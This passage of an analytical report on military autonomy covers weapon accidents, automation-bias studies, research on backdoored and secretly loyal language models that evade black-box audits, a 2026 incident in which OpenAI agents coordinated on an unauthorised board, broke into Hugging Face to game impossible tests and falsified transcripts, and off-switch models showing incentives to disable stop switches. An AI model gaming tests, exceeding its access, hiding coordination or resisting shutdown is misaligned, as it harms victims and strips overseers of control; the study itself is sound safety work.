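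The crew in Kuwait shot down the Tornado after believing software that was wrong, whereas the Vincennes crew shot down the airliner after misreading correct data. Different training might have prevented each accident, since the crew in Kuwait needed to doubt the machine and the Vincennes crew needed to trust it. "More human control" is therefore too vague to be a remedy unless operators also have a way to find out which of their sources is wrong and enough time to use it.

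People and automated systems still make such errors together. In December 2024 another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members survived. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown and a near miss to many problems, some of them systemic.

### Lohatla: a gun that killed nine soldiers

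On October 12, 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and wounded fourteen others during an exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The gun, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon, was a type that can aim under computer control. Early press reports described a computer fault and a gun that nobody could shut down, and people still cite the accident in arguments about killer robots.

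The South African military's inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. According to the inquiry, a small pin sheared in the mechanism that switches the gun between powered and manual operation, and the loaded gun swung round and fired along the line of neighbouring guns. Commentators still disagree about how far the design, the maintenance or the crew was responsible.

If the inquiry was right that a sheared pin caused the Lohatla accident, the case is not evidence about autonomy, because a sheared pin can also kill people on a machine with no computer. The case is still relevant to stop commands, because a gun of this type can fire roughly 18 shells a second, and nobody can be expected to notice a fault, find a switch and press it during a short burst. A strong enough physical barrier to the gun's rotation would have protected the crews beside it whatever the cause.

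### Fire Scout: a helicopter that did not turn back

On August 2, 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unarmed robotic helicopter, from its airfield at Patuxent River, Maryland, when the control link failed. The helicopter was programmed to return and land if this happened, but it kept flying for about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. After about half an hour, operators regained control through another ground station and brought it back. Nobody was hurt.

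The navy blamed a software fault. A return program runs only when the link is down, so a fault in it can go unnoticed through many ordinary flights and then appear when the operators can no longer correct it. Operators regained control through the second ground station, but an enemy jammer could have blocked both stations. The same fault would have been much more serious in an armed helicopter, because for half an hour the people with the authority to stop the aircraft could not do so.

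### The Navy's drone boats in 2025

Fifteen years later, the US Navy had a series of accidents with small uncrewed boats it was testing for Replicator, a $1 billion Pentagon programme to buy thousands of air and sea drones quickly. Some of the boats came from one company and their autonomy software from another, so a fault could lie in the boat, the software, or the connection between them.

In May 2025 the navy tried to launch 30 boats off California. Boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, reportedly rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a Law in Action blog post hostile to Anduril, retells this account from a Wall Street Journal investigation. The navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but in a routine follow-up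 report four sailors raised warnings and personnel complained that company representatives had misguided the military. Anduril said publicly that failures in testing are a normal part of developing weapons quickly.

The boats idled, which is usually what a designer wants from a machine that cannot interpret its instructions. They caused trouble because of where they stopped and how many there were. In a battle, sailors might have had to retrieve them under fire.

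The second accident, on June 23, could easily have killed someone. Support vessels were towing several drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor, with the drones' autonomy software switched off, when one drone suddenly accelerated. It capsized its towboat and threw the captain into the water.

The fullest account is in Manson's *Project Maven*, a book based on more than 200 interviews. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026) reproduces the passage. The boat was running software from the defence contractor L3Harris. Once its autonomy mode came on, it had to stay 80 metres from every other object. It was tied to a towboat, presumably by a shorter rope, so it could not get far enough away. That may explain why it sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat. While the captain was in the water, it turned and came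 back towards him at speed, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain put his own boat in the way, and a third vessel pulled the man out. The episode lasted about three minutes.

A software lock was supposed to prevent the boat from entering autonomy mode in the harbour. According to Manson, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had remotely disabled the lock by mistake. L3Harris replied that the operator did not work for the company, and that its software had proved able to control a mix of uncrewed platforms.

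Other accounts only partly match this one. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a navy spokesperson said that a preliminary investigation pointed to an "inadvertent command" that had turned the engine on, but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused it. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error had both contributed, including a breakdown in communication between the boat's systems and the external autonomy software. L3Harris told Reuters that it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product.

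Manson and the navy both describe a command that the boat should not have received, while the person who spoke to Reuters described a wider failure of software and people. One person's mistake probably doesn't fully explain the accident, because the system's design let a single mistaken message release the lock on a boat tied to a crewed vessel. The people running the programme seem to have agreed, since they added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands and made each boat display its mode prominently.

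The captain of the towboat had the strongest reason to stop the drone but no way to do so. The operator on the dock had some control over it but was further from the danger. Neither Manson nor the navy's statement mentions whether anyone tried to send a stop command. The new button, a form of access control that works on the spot, should help in a harbour but will be of little use when the boats are far out at sea with nobody beside them.

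In July, during another test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second drone boat ran into it. Video obtained by Reuters shows the moving boat striking the other's starboard side, flying over its deck and landing back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) reports that the moving boat approached at high speed and hit a wave just before the impact. Saronic and BlackSea, the rival companies that built the boats, declined to comment, as did the navy.

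As in May, stopping did not keep a boat out of danger, this time because another boat was still moving. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The pause doesn't establish that L3Harris's software caused the collision, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause. A spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach".

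None of the boats in these accidents is known to have carried live ammunition. According to Manson, Replicator's managers were not yet comfortable with arming any uncrewed vessel. Their caution was sensible and probably did more to limit the harm than any switch on board.

### The simulated drone that "killed" its operator

The most widely repeated story of a military machine attacking its operator is about an event that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each strike. In his account, when the operator refused a strike, the drone killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. After training that penalised killing the operator, the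 drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

News outlets around the world reported this as a test the air force had run. The air force denied it, and Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment. He maintained that the outcome was plausible.

The story clearly illustrates how a badly chosen reward could lead a machine to resist its own stop command, but one officer imagined it, so it is not evidence that any machine has done this. The towed boat in California did turn towards a man in the water, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it was trying to harm him or to avoid being switched off.

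### How the causes compare

| Accident | Safeguard | Time available | Why it failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Captain's decision to fire | Under four minutes | Crew misread accurate data |
| Tornado, 2003 | Crew's decision to fire, and IFF | About one minute | Wrong classification, broken IFF, poor communications |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Decisions by crews, and launch procedures | Not published | Two batteries took the jet for a missile, and soldiers broke procedure |
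| Lohatla gun, 2007 | The gun's mechanical controls | Seconds | Disputed; the military blamed a sheared pin |
| Fire Scout, 2010 | Automatic return after a lost link | About half an hour | Software fault |
| Idle boats, May 2025 | Automatic idling | Overnight recovery | The boats stopped, but drifted in the way of others |
| Towed boat, June 2025 | Software lock on autonomy mode | About three minutes | Operator reportedly released the lock by mistake |
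| Boat collision, July 2025 | Not published | Not published | Unknown, though a software problem preceded it |

In the three shootdowns in the table, operators could have stopped the attack by not firing, but they believed a missile or a fighter was coming for them. A working IFF would have saved the Tornado, but a better stop command would not have helped. With the towed boat and the Fire Scout, people knew something was wrong but for a while had no way to intervene. If a weapon acts alone, both failures could happen at once, with nobody aware of the mistake and no link to correct it.

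Several of the safeguards also depended on the systems whose failure they were meant to guard against. The Fire Scout's return program was software on the aircraft itself, and the remote connection that controlled the towed boat could also release its lock. The independent safeguards worked better. A second ground station recovered the Fire Scout, and another captain shielded the man in the water.

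These accidents are evidence about machine faults and honest mistakes, because none involved a hacker, a disloyal supplier or a head of government giving unlawful orders.

### Why accidents do not give a failure rate

A thorough inquiry into a single accident can establish how it happened and prove that this kind of failure is possible. Estimating how often such failures happen also requires knowing how many times the same machine worked safely, which armed forces rarely publish.

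The Patriot cases are a partial exception, and they show how much an accident rate depends on what it is measured against. The two shootdowns amount to 18% of US Patriot engagements, but only about 0.005% of coalition flights. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the rate per observation even smaller.

Two accidents are also too few for a precise estimate. If they happened independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 6,000 flights. That range applies only to Patriot as it was in 2003, because the army has since changed Patriot's software and training, and another war would have a different mix of friends and enemies.

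Secrecy affects which cases people hear about. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, and so are the board of inquiry reports that Hawley drew on. The public knows about the boat collision largely because somebody gave a video to journalists. The capsizing was hard to hide because it happened in a harbour and required help from the Coast Guard. A similar failure at sea, with nobody thrown overboard, might never have become public. Near misses are even less likely to be disclosed, so nobody outside the army can tell how often Patriot mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile and the crew held their fire.

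Databases built from news reports have the same gaps. The AI Incident Database's entry for the capsizing is based on a single press article. A rise in the number of such entries could mean more accidents, more machines in use or more reporters looking for accidents.

War also makes investigation harder. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, Ukrainian investigators could examine the wreckage of the Russian drones but could not question whoever had programmed them.

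Even a long run without accidents can be weak evidence of safety. If a navy's autonomous boats ran for 1,000 hours without a serious accident, and the risk was constant, the navy could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about three accidents per 1,000 hours. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours without a serious accident, and a major software update during that time could make the earlier hours a poor guide to the later ones.

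## Experiments on human supervisors and AI models

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can choose the task and count every attempt. They have tested whether people notice a machine's mistakes, whether auditors can find a loyalty planted in an AI model, and whether AI agents follow their instructions. Hardly any of these experiments involved soldiers, and none involved a working weapon.

### Human approvers and wrong advice

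Having a person approve each strike protects people only if the approver notices when the machine is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured how far people follow a machine's advice by surveying 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail.

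After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten timed rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, a "team member" then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The experimenters randomly described this adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomized whether the advice was right. These three choices gave eight conditions, and in a ninth the participant got no advice.

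Participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. The advice was random and contradicted about half of all first answers, so participants changed their answer in at most about 46% of disagreements. Describing the AI as well tested raised the rate of changed answers by only 1.7 percentage points, while harder rounds raised it by 3.5. Self-confidence had a larger effect. After AI advice, people who had failed every practice round changed more than 25% of their answers, while those with a perfect practice score changed 18%.

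Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on what people already knew about AI. Their model predicts that people with the least background in AI change 20% of their answers after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. They suggest that beginners know enough to trust AI but not enough to see its limits. This is plausible, but few participants were near the top of the scale for AI background, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

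These figures measure how much the machine's advice influenced people, not how many of its errors they caught. Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since good advice can lead someone to correct a wrong answer.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had 558 people identify targets from memory. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember what the mark had been. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, though participants didn't know that. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

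In the first experiment, held in a laboratory, participants reversed 58.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, held online, they reversed 67.3%, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot had told them that it could be wrong. Its appearance made little difference, since people still reversed their identifications 65.1% of the time when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model how armed forces identify targets.

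#### The West Point experiment

Cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did better than civilians on the same aircraft task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%.

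Those percentages probably understate the problem, because the totals seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44% of them. That makes about 519 rounds with advice, right or wrong, which is close to the 516 that Kahn and colleagues count. In a separate analysis of only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for differences between the groups, the figure is 8.3% for cadets, still about half the civilians' 18.2%.

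The same problem affects another finding by Kahn and colleagues, that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. They count advice as followed only if the participant changed an answer. A cadet who started with the right answer and kept it after the AI gave the same answer would apparently count as having rejected correct advice. The figure is therefore poor evidence that cadets distrust AI.

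None of these rates measures how many AI errors got past the cadets, but a rough estimate is possible. The cadets averaged 77% accuracy in practice. If their first answers were equally accurate in the 516 easier rounds, and the AI was wrong in half of those rounds, then in about 59 of the 258 the cadet had already made the same mistake as the AI and had no reason to change. Cadets also switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 20 rounds. In total, they would have missed about 79 of the AI's 258 errors, or 31%. The true figure may be higher, because there was no time pressure in practice. If this estimate is roughly right, more AI errors got through because cadets had made the same mistake themselves than because they deferred to the AI.

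The civilians had averaged only 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two options, so they had good reason to listen to others. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and the gap remained, which suggests that ability did not fully explain it. They think military education may have helped but say they cannot prove it. They surveyed the two groups three years apart, and fewer than half of the cadets they contacted completed the survey.

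Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, although its advice was equally unreliable either way. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-judged trust, but only the description differed. An officer who relies on a supplier's account of its own testing could be misled in the same way.

#### Approving a real strike

The cadets and Holbrook's participants probably performed differently largely because of the evidence they had. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. An operator watching blurred drone video with the software's label on top is more like Holbrook's participants, as was the Patriot crew in Kuwait with its radar symbol. A second sensor, or a person on the ground who can see the target, would probably help such an operator more than an instruction to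 be sceptical.

Approvers may do worse in service than they did in the experiments, for two reasons. Participants gave their own answer before they heard the advice, whereas an operator who approves a machine's target usually sees the machine's choice first. The advice was also wrong half the time. A classifier that an army would buy would be wrong far less often, and its operators would get used to agreeing with it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

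Armed forces could copy the first feature by making operators record their own identification of a target before the software shows its answer. They could also mix false targets into training and count how many their operators catch. That count would be better evidence about a particular unit than any survey of civilians or students.

### Audits for hidden loyalties

A person who approves targets may catch a bad one, but cannot tell whether somebody built a secret loyalty into the software that proposed it. Researchers have studied this risk by planting hidden behaviour in language models and then trying to remove or find it.

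In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write insecure code when the prompt stated a particular year. They then gave the model standard safety training, which included rewarding good behaviour and training it on prompts that brought out the bad behaviour. The planted behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on these prompts sometimes only taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the problem harder to see. Researchers later found that simple measurements of a model's internal activity could detect such behaviour, but it is unclear whether they would work on a model trained to defeat them.

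In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated systems that score AI answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for the hidden aim without knowing what it was. The three teams that had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, found it. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed to find the aim.

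#### A loyalty to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty to a person in AI models, which neither of those experiments did. They describe their models as the first of this kind. They retrained three sizes of Qwen, an openly available language model. The largest had 32 billion parameters, which is small next to the leading commercial models. If a user expressed extreme views that would benefit one particular politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. Lamerton and Roger also trained it on near misses, such as similar conversations about other politicians, in which it refused.

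The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations of the right kind. It appeared for the wrong politician in at most one conversation in 100, and the model's answers to ordinary requests hardly changed.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to find the loyalty using black-box methods, in which an auditor sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. They used five techniques, from asking direct questions to letting the model write both sides of a conversation, and varied how much the auditor knew. Auditors never exposed the loyalty when they knew only that the model might have a secret one, or when they also knew what kind of conversation triggered it. Knowing the politician's name helped, but the best technique still succeeded in only 17% of attempts. Petri, an automated auditing program, generally could not distinguish the loyal models from unmodified ones unless it was given both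 the name and the trigger.

Even a 17% success rate is useful to an auditor who has guessed the right name, because the auditor can keep asking. If the attempts are independent, 13 of them give about a 90% chance of at least one success. But a real plotter would probably hide a few harmful examples among many innocent ones. When Lamerton and Roger diluted the harmful conversations to an eighth of the training data or less, direct questions exposed the loyalty in at most one attempt in 30.

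The auditors may have found so little because the loyalty was fragile, which would be less worrying. Even when Petri was given both the name and the trigger, it brought out the behaviour in only 40% to 50% of audits of the three main models, and hardly ever in the diluted ones. A loyalty that seldom appears outside conversations like those in its training is hard to find, but it would also be of limited use to someone planning a coup. Lamerton and Roger think that a well-resourced attacker with better training data could make it more reliable. Nobody has yet shown whether a more reliable loyalty would be easier to detect.

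Audits can also raise false alarms. In audits with full information, the smallest model that had not been trained to be loyal to anyone still gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time. An auditor therefore needs a clean version of the model for comparison, but a customer who doubts the supplier's honesty may not be able to get one.

Without a suspect, the auditor has to test every combination of person and trigger. Testing 50 possible people and 200 possible triggers, with 20 audits for each pair, would take 200,000 audits. A defence ministry could start with a much shorter list of people, including the supplier's owner and its own head of government, but the list of possible triggers would still be long.

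#### Searching the training data

Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger gave another AI model random samples of 100 conversations and asked it to rate how worrying each one was. When one conversation in eight was harmful, seven got the highest rating, and five of those had been planted. When about one in 32 was harmful, three got the highest rating, and one of those had been planted. Finding one planted conversation may be enough to start an investigation.

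The method is less thorough than those figures suggest. A sample of 100 should contain about 12 planted conversations in the first case and three in the second, so more than half of them probably did not get the top rating. The planted conversations were also fairly easy to recognise because they encouraged political violence. Lamerton and Roger warn that other researchers have already found ways to pass a behaviour to a model through innocent-looking data.

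#### From chatbots to target recognition

Lamerton and Roger's results are a reason to doubt that the Pentagon's tests of Claude would find a narrow loyalty, because those tests also relied on the model's answers to prompts. The Pentagon could, however, test far more heavily than two researchers did. The right to inspect a supplier's training data looks more valuable, but a supplier who had planted a loyalty would have a strong reason to remove the evidence before handing over the data.

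An auditor cannot question a drone's image classifier about its loyalties, and a plotter has less to teach it than a language model. A simple backdoor is enough to make a drone never attack vehicles with a certain marking. When Lamerton and Roger planted a fixed trigger phrase in a language model for comparison, it worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the flexible loyalty needed about 60,000 to work 70% of the time. Those figures may not hold for an image classifier. Still, simple sabotage of a weapon is probably easier than giving it a flexible loyalty, and a few mislabelled photographs in the training data would look much less suspicious than a conversation that encourages violence.

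Audits would matter most for the language models further up the chain, where a secret loyalty could influence many strikes without any change to the drones.

### AI agents that exceed their instructions

A system with no planted loyalty may still ignore the limits its operators set. In several laboratory tests since 2025, language models have sometimes interfered with a mechanism meant to shut them down before they finished a task. Researchers disagree about whether this shows resistance to being stopped or confusion about which instruction took priority.

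A much larger case arose by accident in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills. AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model and acknowledges that the models ran with reduced safeguards.

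Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 later took part in the attack.

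Many of these agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They looked for a way to pass the test anyway, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but still joined in.

The agents also developed something like a chain of command with no human in it. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with that agent, sometimes through other agents. The agents also adopted conventions for telling one another to hold or stop. OpenAI had the authority to give such orders, but it did not yet know the group existed.

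#### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face had begun to respond before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials after an internal investigation. OpenAI discovered the connection when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

The first message on the board dates from July 8, and the attack on Hugging Face began on July 11. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and press coverage of it date OpenAI's discovery and the start of containment to July 20, about nine days after the attack began. By then the attack had largely ended. Many of the agents' runs had stopped on July 12, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and activity on the board had fallen sharply by the end of July 13.

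Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The behaviour had emerged in the company's research more than two months before the incident, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news story about the technical report. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That may be true, but it is the company's own judgement, made after the incident.

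The independent investigation was also limited. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on AI, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Their approximate counts of agents are probably sound, but their explanations of why the agents acted as they did are less certain.

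#### Evidence about command

The delay came before any stop command, so this did not test whether agents obey one. OpenAI first had to find out what its agents were doing. A commander whose drones went beyond their orders would have the same problem, with much less time to solve it. OpenAI's agents also left a very detailed written record, which a drone without a data link would not.

If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of the agents used the board. More than half of those joined the attack, so several hundred agents acted together even though they were a small share of the total. In an armed swarm, the share of machines that exceed their orders may matter less than whether those machines can recruit others.

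In Colonel Hamilton's hypothetical scenario, a drone attacked its own side's equipment to keep earning points. OpenAI's agents actually broke into their own company's systems in pursuit of a test score, but those agents were language models that could write programs, read about how the test worked and argue over a plan. The classifier on a cheap drone can do none of this, so although it may attack the wrong object, it won't organise other drones to help.

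The comparison is closer for language models that plan missions or direct swarms, such as those the Pentagon sought in its drone contest. The members of a swarm have to communicate, so designers cannot rely on isolation as OpenAI did. Designers would have to monitor the machines' messages to one another and keep a stop command on a separate channel. They should also decide in advance what the machines do when a mission is impossible, for example when they are ordered to find armoured vehicles in a valley that has none.

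## Mathematical models of stop switches and shared authority

OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems in pursuit of a test score. Since 2015, researchers have used mathematical models to study the related problem of whether a machine that maximises a score can have a reason to let people stop it. In these models, saying that a machine "prefers" an option means only that its program gives that option the highest score.

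The models concern machines that can plan ways to avoid being switched off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) note in *Corrigibility* that programmers can easily make a simpler machine stop at the press of a button. The cheap drones that hit Zaporizhzhia therefore fall outside these models, but AI that plans missions or directs swarms might not.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*, which may be positive or negative. The human knows *U*, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. The robot moves first and has three options:

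- It can act at once, bypassing the human. The result is worth *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then allows it, for a result of *U*, or switches the robot off, for a result of 0.

The robot's score is the benefit to the human, so they have the same goal. A human who never makes mistakes allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting therefore yields the larger of *U* and 0, written max(*U*, 0). The robot must choose before it learns *U*, so it compares averages, written E. Acting is worth E[*U*], switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

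Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Waiting is therefore never worse than the robot's best alternative. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, because the robot learns which from the human's decision.

Suppose a drone has found what looks like an armoured vehicle. It is one with probability 0.8, in which case destroying it is worth +10, and it is a bus with probability 0.2, in which case destroying it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A perfect supervisor would allow an attack on the armoured vehicle and stop an attack on the bus, so leaving the stop switch alone and waiting for the supervisor is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is 4 more than acting at once.

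### Supervisors who make mistakes

Now suppose the supervisor makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever kind of vehicle it is. Waiting is then worth:

0.8 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20*e* = 8 − 12*e*

This is more than 4 only when *e* is below one third. With a worse supervisor, the drone scores higher by disabling the switch.

Let *r* be the share of good attacks that the supervisor wrongly stops, and *m* the share of bad attacks that they wrongly approve. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − *r*) − 4*m*. If the supervisor approves everything, *r* = 0 and *m* = 1, so waiting is worth 4, the same as acting alone. Automation bias can therefore make a supervisor useless without giving the drone a reason to bypass them. But if the supervisor caught every bus and also stopped more than half of the good attacks, waiting would be worth less than 4, and these needless stops would give the drone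 a reason to act alone.

Jamming has the same effect as a supervisor stopping the drone needlessly. If the drone must give up whenever it cannot reach its supervisor, and this happens half the time, waiting for even a perfect supervisor is worth only 4. A drone that could choose whether to ask would gain nothing by asking.

Better target recognition also means that the drone will wait only for a more reliable supervisor. If the drone is 99% sure that the vehicle is armoured, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it waits only if the supervisor is wrong less than about 2% of the time. This is reasonable if the 99% is accurate, but an overconfident drone will act without waiting for the correction it needs.

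Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern when the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². They write the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option as:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π′ measures how steeply the human's chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the human's knowledge, and the second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch because the second term is larger.

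*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. This is more generous than assuming a constant error rate *e*, and probably too generous for an operator who has to identify a vehicle from blurred video. The paper also warns designers that a robot unsure of everything would be of little use. In its simulations, this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

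Later work weakens the result even for sensible supervisors. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an uncertain machine might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it did, it might not be certain to learn what people prefer.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. In its example, an assistant writes code to delete files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which kind of code it has written. If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide from the version alone. The best joint plan is for the assistant to run one kind of code without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational. A drone and its commander often have the same problem, since the drone has the close-up picture and the commander knows where friendly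 troops are. Sending the picture to the commander would help only if the link can carry it.

### Whose aims the machine serves

*U* measures the benefit to one person, whom the model treats as well-meaning. Suppose that person is an officer staging a coup, and the action is to fire on protesters. If the officer values clearing the square at +10 and doesn't care about the deaths, *U* is +10. The proof still holds, so the robot defers to the officer, and the off switch works perfectly, but only the officer can use it.

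The off-switch game therefore addresses the risk that a machine misunderstands its commander. It gives no protection against a commander, supplier or head of government with bad aims, and the machine's designer decides which of them counts as the human in the game. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the result assumes the machine is already trying to serve a human's aims, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

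One response is to make the machine serve several people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a second human to future work. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) covers the general case, in which one robot serves any number of people who may want very different things. Impossibility results from voting theory then apply, including Gibbard's theorem. It implies that when there are three or more possible outcomes, any non-random way of combining people's choices either lets one person dictate the outcome or sometimes rewards someone for misrepresenting their wishes.

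Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem by having people do a large enough share of the work themselves before the robot acts, so that they lose something by misleading it. The robot then maximises the sum of everyone's benefits. This might suit colleagues on a shared project, but a drone does not serve the people below it. Even if the designers included those people in the sum, a large enough gain to others could outweigh their deaths.

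### What the corrigibility theorems prove

An agent is corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. Soares and colleagues studied a small part of this problem, a machine with a shutdown button, and set five requirements for its scoring rule:

1. The machine shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
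4. It builds other machines only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal task.

The obvious way to build a stop switch is to score the machine's task normally and give it a fixed reward for shutting down when told to. This provably fails if the reward is too low or too high. Suppose that finishing a mission is worth 10, shutting down is worth 2, and the commander will press the button with probability 0.5. The machine's expected score is 6. If interfering with its receiver cuts the chance of shutdown to 0.1 but lowers the mission's value to 9, its expected score rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so it interferes. If shutting down is worth 20, the machine scores higher by provoking the commander into pressing the button, perhaps by doing something harmful.

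A shutdown reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives here, but the mission's value changes as the machine learns more. Soares and colleagues examined utility indifference, which continually adjusts the shutdown reward to match the value the machine expects from continuing. They prove that such a machine shuts down when told to and will not accept any loss just to change the chance that the switch is pressed.

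The method has two serious flaws. One is that a machine writing software for heavy construction equipment would not go to even the slightest trouble to make that equipment obey the shutdown button. This is because the adjustment compensates the machine for whatever goes wrong after the button is pressed. A swarm controller built this way would stop on command but might leave its drones flying.

The second flaw is that the machine effectively plans as though nobody will ever press the button. If it gets 10 when a coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, it should expect 5. But if it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the only outcome without a press is heads, so it calculates an expected score of 10. Similarly, a machine on a mission might arrange its own shutdown whenever the mission began to go badly.

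Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was still "wide-open". They also found it hard to define a safe shutdown. A machine halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped at once, and so would a drone that cut its motors over a crowd.

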